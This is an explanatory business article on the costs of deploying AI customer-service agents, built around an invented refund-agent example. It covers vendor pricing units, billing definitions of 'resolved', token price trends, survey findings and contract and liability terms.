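Here *r* is the run price, which is what the shop pays for the agent to work on one case. An employee checks each case for *m* minutes, and a minute of her time costs *w*. People take over a share *q* of all cases, at a cost of *h* each. A share *e* ends in an error that nobody catches, and such an error does damage *d* on average. With a new set of invented figures, the refund agent costs $3.10 a case:

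| Cost | Calculation | Per case |
|---|---|---|
| Run price | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Checking | 1 minute × $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Cases passed to people | 20% × $6 | $1.20 |
| Uncaught errors | 1% × $80 | $0.80 |
| Total | | $3.10 |

Halving the vendor's price saves $0.25 a case, while halving the share of cases passed to people saves $0.60. The second saving depends on the agent handling the extra cases correctly. If it keeps another 10% of all cases and more than 7.5% of those extra cases end in an uncaught error, the errors cost more than the $0.60 saved.

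The minute of checking also costs $0.60, so it pays for itself only if it prevents at least that much damage. If 1% of cases still contain an error after the check, reviewers must catch at least 43% of the errors to prevent that much.

The shop needs to do the same calculation for its staff. If they spend $4 of working time on a case and, like the agent, leave uncaught errors in 1% of cases, a case costs $4.80 without the agent. The agent then saves $1.70 a case, or $17,000 a month on 10,000 cases, which covers the $144,000 installation fee in about eight and a half months, before maintenance and testing. If the agent left uncaught errors in 2% of cases and the staff in 1%, the agent would cost more than the staff once *d*, the average damage from an error, exceeded $170. Since *d* is usually a guess, the shop should try several values.

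In other kinds of work, the operator throws some results away and spreads their cost over the rest. If a coding agent costs $2 per attempt, each review takes $10 of a developer's time, and the project accepts half of the changes, each accepted change costs $24.

### What vendors charge for

The run price depends on the unit the vendor charges by. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists prices per user, per action, per conversation and per resolution. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk* lists a price of $0.99 per outcome. Model providers charge by the token. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, used models whose list prices on 6 October ranged from six cents to $10 per million input tokens and from 40 cents to $50 per million output tokens.

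Suppose the shop has ten employees and handles 10,000 cases a month, of which 8,000 count as resolved. Each case takes three billable actions, 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The usage figures are invented, but the prices are current.

| Unit | List price | Monthly bill | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Salesforce: $125 per user | $1,250 | More employees with access |
| Token | The range above | $16 to $2,500 | More steps, longer histories, a dearer model |
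| Action | Salesforce: $0.10 | $3,000 | More actions per case |
| Conversation | Salesforce: $2 | $20,000 | More conversations, resolved or not |
| Resolution | Fin: $0.99 | $7,920 | More cases that meet Fin's definition |
| Resolution | Salesforce: $2 | $16,000 | More cases that meet Salesforce's definition |

These bills cover different things. The seat price is for agents that employees use, so it would not cover one that talks to customers. The token price covers only the model, so the shop would still need a harness. Salesforce's examples of action pricing leave out some charges, such as those for its data service.

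Each unit also rewards different behaviour. A vendor that charges by seat earns the same whether or not the agent works well, and loses revenue if the agent lets the customer employ fewer people. With action pricing, the vendor earns more when the agent repeats an action. In one of Salesforce's examples, an agent searches for free slots twice while booking an appointment, and the customer pays for both searches.

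A buyer should recalculate vendors' pricing examples before using them in a budget. For a phone reservation with four actions, Salesforce lists 120 credits and a cost of $0.15, but at $500 per 100,000 credits the call costs $0.60. The example's monthly total of $180 for 300 calls also works out to $0.60 per call.

It is hard to predict a bill from the total number of tokens because different kinds of token have different prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the spending of a coding agent running on the model Kimi K3 at low reasoning effort. Output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost. Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and charges less for, made up 89.9% of the tokens but 26.8% of the cost.

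Salesforce has changed its mind about which unit to charge for. It first charged $2 per conversation, which drew criticism. It then added a price of $0.10 per action (Salesforce, 2025). In July 2026 it began charging per resolution for Help Agent, a ready-made customer-service agent. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* mentions similar moves by Oracle, HubSpot and Pegasystems, and predicts haggling over definitions.

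### How the definition of "resolved" moves the bill

Salesforce promised in its launch announcement that a customer who asks for a person or "walks away unhappy" would cost the operator nothing. The billing rule is less generous. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, obtained it from a Salesforce executive, Prasad Raje. Salesforce bills a session as resolved if it meets three conditions:

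1. The customer and the agent exchange at least two turns of messages.
2. The customer's final feedback is not explicitly negative.
3. The session ends without the customer escalating to a person, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

If a customer stops responding and gives no feedback, the conversation counts as resolved after two hours in a chat or ten minutes on the phone. Martin asked about somebody who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, and Raje answered that Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves. The operator therefore pays $2 even when a customer leaves unhappy without saying so.

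When a customer stops replying, Fin's charge depends on its agent's last message. Fin doesn't charge if that message was a clarifying question, but if it was an answer, the silence can count as an assumed resolution and cost $0.99. A follow-up by the operator's own staff doesn't cancel the charge. The company, then called Intercom, had told customers at an event that a follow-up would cancel the charge, but corrected this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a forum discussion with a customer, bosbeest.

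In an invented month of 10,000 refund conversations, 5,000 customers confirm that the answer helped, 3,000 fall silent after an answer and 2,000 ask for a person. Of the silent customers, 1,000 later telephone the shop. At $2 per resolution, the bill depends on the definition:

| A case is resolved if the customer… | Cases billed | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| confirms that the answer helped | 5,000 | $10,000 |
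| confirms or falls silent | 8,000 | $16,000 |
| confirms or falls silent, and doesn't come back by any channel within 30 days | 7,000 | $14,000 |

Under the first definition, the vendor gets nothing for satisfied customers who leave without confirming, so it has a reason to make the agent pester people for confirmation. Under the second, the vendor gets paid when customers give up. If the "talk to a person" button were less visible and 500 of the 2,000 requests were never made as a result, the vendor would earn another $1,000. The third is probably the fairest, but the shop has to match telephone calls to chats, and the vendor has to trust the shop's records.

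A worse flaw for refunds is that all three definitions measure the customer's reaction rather than whether the agent was right. An overpaid customer may well thank the agent, which earns the vendor its $2, while a customer whose late claim the agent correctly refuses may leave angry feedback, which earns the vendor nothing. Even if the vendor intends no harm, tuning the agent to raise the resolution rate will make mistakes in the customer's favor look like improvements.

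The shop can avoid this by paying only for cases, including correct refusals, in which its own records show the right order, amount and policy rule. Salesforce told Martin that in a dispute it can supply session counts and full transcripts, which let the operator verify that Salesforce applied its rules but would not settle whether the agent should have paid.

The same problem arises in sales. Fin charges $9.99 when its agent decides that a prospect meets the operator's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that the prospect doesn't. The operator should recheck a sample of the prospects the agent approved.

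*Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing. It also points out that Salesforce charges about twice as much per resolution as Fin, a company it is buying. Salesforce (2026) announced the purchase, for about $3.6 billion, in June and expected to complete it in the last quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. A buyer that signs with Fin should ask whether its price and definition would still apply after the sale.

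### Why cheaper tokens need not mean cheaper results

A shop's run price may not fall by itself, even though models are getting cheaper. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the price of AI is falling thirteenfold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, but that much of the progress on benchmarks had required costlier models.

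Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analyzed 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year, but new models offered more capability at similar prices. After adjusting for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%.

Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell. Two of the three price series rose and one fell, and all the intervals included zero. The main weakness was that tokens per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months as well. Zhu also withdrew the per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. These findings don't refute Epoch AI's estimate, which follows the cheapest route to a given performance across models and settings, because Zhu's data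 cover only 14 of the 87 models on that route.

A task can cost more even when the price per token falls, because its cost is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. If the price falls by 40% and the agent uses twice as many tokens, the task costs 20% more. Agents use a lot of tokens because the harness resends the history at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents' token use varied widely between coding problems and between runs, and that using more tokens did not bring more success.

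The choice of model and harness can affect cost more than years of falling prices. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, the same basic agent cost $0.055 a task with a GLM model and $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times as much. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. Even compacting the history multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.8.

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues that costs per task are rising mainly because the tasks are getting longer. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks that they complete half of the time. That estimate doesn't include the cost of checking which half of the runs failed.

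Refund cases don't get longer as models improve, so the shop could benefit as the same level of performance gets cheaper. If it pays by the token, it saves money when it switches to a cheaper model that works equally well, but if it pays by resolution, the vendor keeps the saving until the shop negotiates a new price.

The saving would be modest either way. If the run price fell thirteenfold, from $0.50 to $0.04, the total cost of a case would fall by 15%, from $3.10 to $2.64. A cheaper model that raised uncaught errors from 1% to 2% would add $0.80 to the cost of a case, more than the whole $0.50 run price.

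### Whether companies see the savings

Companies are using agents more widely, but surveys don't show a matching rise in the number reporting higher profits. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. The respondents came from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

| Respondents who report that… | 2025 | 2026 |
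|---|---|---|
| their company, with revenue of $1 billion or more, is scaling agents | 27% | 40% |
| their smaller company is scaling agents | 22% | 22% |
| AI added something to their company's profit before interest and tax | about 37% | 37% |

The flat 37% doesn't show that agents are unprofitable, because the question covers every kind of AI and a company counts once whether AI raised its profit by 0.1% or by 10%. Gains may also take longer than a year to appear. A saving of $17,000 a month could matter to a department but would be too small to notice in the accounts of a company with a billion dollars in revenue. Respondents did report lower costs within particular functions, and service operations, which would include refunds, was among the functions they named most often.

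The 37% also doesn't show that AI raised profits at those companies. Profit depends on sales, prices and wages too, and a respondent can't observe what it would have been without AI. Of the 1,490 people who described their own use of AI at work, 44% held top executive posts, and some of them presumably approved the spending. McKinsey sells advice on making AI profitable. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but in METR's trial with programmers, that kind of impression was wrong.

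Expectations about staffing were also unreliable. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their company's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. This matters to the shop because most of the agent's benefit is saved staff time. Refunds take $40,000 of staff time a month without the agent, while checking and handovers take $18,000 with it. The shop gains from the $22,000 difference only if it pays for fewer hours, avoids hiring or has other useful work for the same people. Otherwise, the agent adds $5,000 a month in fees and saves nothing on wages.

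Counting output leads to a similar mistake. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled the number of changes per developer, but more code earns money only if customers value what it does.

About 20% of McKinsey's survey respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had constrained their company's use of AI. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the report, says token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen.

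### Turning a claim into a commitment

If the vendor is confident that the agent resolves 80% of cases under human supervision, the shop can ask it to put those claims in the contract. The numbers in these sample terms are invented:

| Subject | A term the shop could ask for |
|---|---|
| Task and measure | Of all refund cases the shop receives, the agent closes at least 75% correctly by the shop's payment records, measured each month on 200 random cases |
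| Oversight | The harness sends no payment before an employee approves it, and her screen shows the order, the policy, earlier refunds and the photograph |
| Traces | The shop can export every trace, during the contract and for a year afterwards |
| Model changes | The vendor gives 14 days' notice of a new model or harness, or one day's notice after learning of a change it did not choose |
| New tests | The shop can rerun its own cases before a change, and can limit the agent to drafting refunds until it has done so |
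| Human labour | The vendor names every firm whose staff can see or change cases, and reports how many cases they touched |
| Liability | The vendor repays any sum the agent pays without approval or above the price of the order |
| Exit | The shop can leave, with a refund of prepaid fees, if the agent misses the measure two months in a row |

The 75% threshold allows for chance variation in the sample. If the agent closes 80% of cases correctly and the contract requires 80%, a monthly sample of 200 will fall short almost half the time. With a threshold of 75%, the same agent fails about one month in 30, while an agent that has dropped to 70% fails more than nine months in ten.

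The oversight term covers only the vendor's part of the job. The vendor can guarantee the order of events and what the screen shows. If the shop's own employees approve the payments, the shop has to give them enough time and measure their catch rate. The vendor can help by supporting seeded tests, for example by blocking the invented payments. If the vendor supplies the reviewers, the shop can also ask for a minimum catch rate.

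Companies that outsource work have long negotiated for lists of important subcontractors, advance notice of changes and a right to refuse them, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary. A call centre that completes the agent's cases is also a subcontractor, so a buyer could use the same terms to require disclosure of this human labour.

Payment terms affect the value of an exit clause. According to Martin, Salesforce charges the least when a customer pays for the full term in advance, and unused credits don't carry over to the next term. A shop that has prepaid for a year has less reason to leave in March, even if the agent is failing. Salesforce also sells usage month by month without a commitment, which costs more but makes it easier to leave. Fin offers a 14-day trial with unlimited outcomes, which is long enough to run 200 old cases.

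### Who answers for the model

Vendors often reply that they can't promise how the agent will behave, because they don't control the model. The article on Mondaq sets out their reasons. They rent the model on standard terms they have little power to change. The provider can alter, restrict or retire the model, often giving vendors no more notice than anyone else. Vendors didn't train the model and can't test every output. If they compensate a customer for the model's mistake, they have no matching claim against the provider.

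Buyers answer that the vendor chose the model, manages the relationship with its provider and charges for the combined service. The customer usually has no contract with the provider and can't make a claim against it. Vendors used a similar argument when they moved their software to rented cloud servers, and customers did not accept it. The two sides eventually agreed to share responsibility, and backup systems, insurance and higher prices covered part of the risk.

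The comparison with the cloud is limited. A cloud failure mostly makes a service unavailable, which everyone notices, but a change of model can leave the refund agent running normally while it makes different decisions about who gets paid. This explains why a vendor hesitates to guarantee those decisions and why a shop can't accept a contract that excludes them altogether.

The article suggests a compromise based on what the vendor does control. The vendor accepts liability if the agent goes outside agreed limits, such as a maximum payment or a required approval, unless the customer's instructions caused it. Within those limits, the vendor promises that the agent will follow the agreed workflow and meet a measured success rate, but not that every decision will be right. If the model changes, the customer can reduce the agent's authority until new tests are complete, and can end the contract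 if the agent no longer meets the standard.

This division is sensible, but it is lawyers' advice on what to ask for, not evidence of what vendors accept. Some terms do the opposite. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This two-word quotation doesn't show whether the clause has exceptions, so the shop should read the clause in full and ask its vendor which of the model provider's terms apply to the shop.

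The shop is still responsible to its customers, whatever its contract with the vendor says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but a tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had said. If the refund agent promises the woman with the kettle $64, the shop will probably have to pay, and the contract determines only whether it can recover any of the money from the vendor. A bill that two US senators announced in October 2026 would make companies civilly and criminally liable if their agents break into other systems, but it is not law.

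A cap on the vendor's liability can leave the shop with much of a loss. Suppose the vendor changes the model and the agent then overpays refunds by $100 in 2% of cases for a month, losing the shop $20,000. If the contract caps liability at three months of fees, at $5,000 a month, the shop can recover at most $15,000, and only after proving the cause from the traces. Limiting each refund to the price of the order would have prevented the loss.

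Small companies may have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but they don't need the vendor's consent to choose monthly billing over a long commitment, keep their own copy of the payment records or rerun their test cases every month. At $0.50 a run, 200 cases cost $100 in fees, though the staff time to grade the results costs more.
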